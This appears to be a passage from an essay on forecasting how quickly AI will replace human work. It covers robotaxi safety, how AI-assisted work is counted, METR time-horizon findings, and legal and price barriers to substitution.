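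Human drivers have not visibly narrowed the gap so far. An earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites, found 80 percent fewer injury crashes for Waymo. If human drivers reduced their crash rate by 3 percent a year and Waymo's stayed the same, they would need about 53 years to match it. However, Waymo has a clear advantage only on roads like those it uses, and its taxis drive exclusively on urban roads that it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

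### Workers who use AI

Suppose a translator who needs ten hours for a job learns to do it in seven by starting from an AI draft. A forecaster could accurately say either that human translation has become 43 percent more productive or that AI has taken over 30 percent of the translator's work. The two descriptions lead to different forecasts.

In a hypothetical profession, AI does 10 percent of the work in 2026, mostly within projects that people oversee, and completes 1 percent of projects alone. The odds double every year in both cases. A forecaster who counts assisted work as partial substitution will predict that AI will do half of the work in a little over three years. A forecaster who treats assisted workers as an improved incumbent will count only the projects that AI completes alone, and will predict that AI will complete half of all projects alone in more than six and a half years.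 Both forecasters accept the same facts, and their predictions differ by three and a half years because they classify assisted work differently.

The choice also affects comparisons of quality. AI alone can at best match a worker who uses it well, because that worker is free to submit its output unchanged. Such "passive pasting" is common enough that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest it may explain some of the gains in experiments on simple tasks. When the worker does use AI well, the comparison depends on whether the person's contribution is worth the fee. An editor who charges $200 per draft and corrects one serious mistake in every ten AI drafts costs the client $2,000 per mistake, which is worth paying for a contract but not for a blog post.

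METR (2026) points out that to know how much faster a model makes people, one has to measure not only its time horizon but also how long they spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the work themselves. If AI can complete a task that would take a person ten hours, but the person spends two hours explaining it and three hours checking the result, they work only twice as fast. The assisted method improves as people learn to delegate and check more efficiently, even if the AI stays the same.

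Neither way of counting is enough to predict how many people will have jobs. If translators produce 43 percent more per hour and clients buy 43 percent more translation because it has become cheaper, translators work as many hours as before. An employment forecast therefore needs a separate estimate of demand.

No single definition of substitution suits every purpose. A client deciding whether to hire anyone should compare AI alone with a person who uses AI. A student choosing a career needs to know how many hours of human work will remain, so for the student, the work AI does in assisted projects counts as substitution.

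### Prices, laws and work that needs a person

Incumbents can delay substitution without improving much. Better performance only briefly delays a challenger that improves quickly, but a law can delay it however fast it improves. If a country requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis for the next three years, AI cannot fully replace doctors there for three years, whether it doubles in ability every year or every 3.6 months. Long contracts and professional licences have the same effect.

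Common forecasts leave these responses out. According to a review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, studies of which jobs are most exposed to AI usually assess whether AI could do the work and ignore the economic, legal and social obstacles to using it. The review also found that American companies adopting AI had cut their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13 percent, while in Denmark the economic effects were smaller than 1 percent. The same AI systems were available in both countries, so something other than the systems' ability must explain much of the difference.

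The Remote Labor Index also excludes many of the jobs people might retreat to. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires client contact (such as tutoring), work in a team (such as project management), and physical work (such as local photography). An agent that scored 100 percent on the index might still do worse than people in those jobs.

People also keep an advantage where success is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the results useful. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own daily work, and that none of the models met the standard it expects of its employees.

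Lower prices are probably the weakest of these responses. Freelancers can cut their fees only so far, while Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at 20 percent less per token than the version before it. A lower fee helps only if the freelancer's price is close to the cost of using AI. If AI can do a $200 job for $20, a freelancer who cuts the fee to $100 still costs five times as much.

### The pace of AI progress

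The opposing argument is that AI will also take over the new work people turn to. Mazeika and colleagues compare AI with the electronic calculator, which replaced human calculators but could not do the jobs they moved into. An AI with general cognitive skills could learn those jobs too. If the length of tasks AI can handle kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 100-fold while someone spent two years retraining.

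AI is already improving at some of the tasks that seemed safe from it. On METR's task of designing AI tests, every model was "clearly below the bar" a year ago, but Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". Anthropic reports that scores on a simulated robot-control test rose from 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1 to 64.9 percent for Fable 5.2. Controlling a real robot in someone's home is harder than controlling a simulated one, so this test is weaker evidence about physical work than the Remote Labor Index is about freelance projects.

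AI may also be speeding up its own development. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes a METR study which found that Anthropic's scores on a range of tests had been improving faster since that date. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration, though it had no decisive evidence. If AI did cause it, forecasts that extend the earlier trend will predict advances later than they happen, and any improvement by people will offset even less of AI's progress than the table above suggests.

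This argument is convincing for responses that depend on people getting better or faster. A 30 percent gain would be exceptional for a whole profession, yet on present trends it would offset only about six weeks of AI progress on METR's tasks. The argument is less convincing for responses that depend on laws or on clients' preference for a person, because a more capable AI does not by itself change either.

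Faster progress in AI can still strengthen the case for repealing a law that requires a human professional. If a professional charges $200 for work that AI can do equally well for $20, the law costs the client $180. Cutting AI's price to $2 raises that cost by only $18, so further price cuts add little to the case for repeal. Improvements in quality can add much more. Once a system misses fewer tumours than the doctor who has to check its work, the law may harm patients' health as well as raise their bills.
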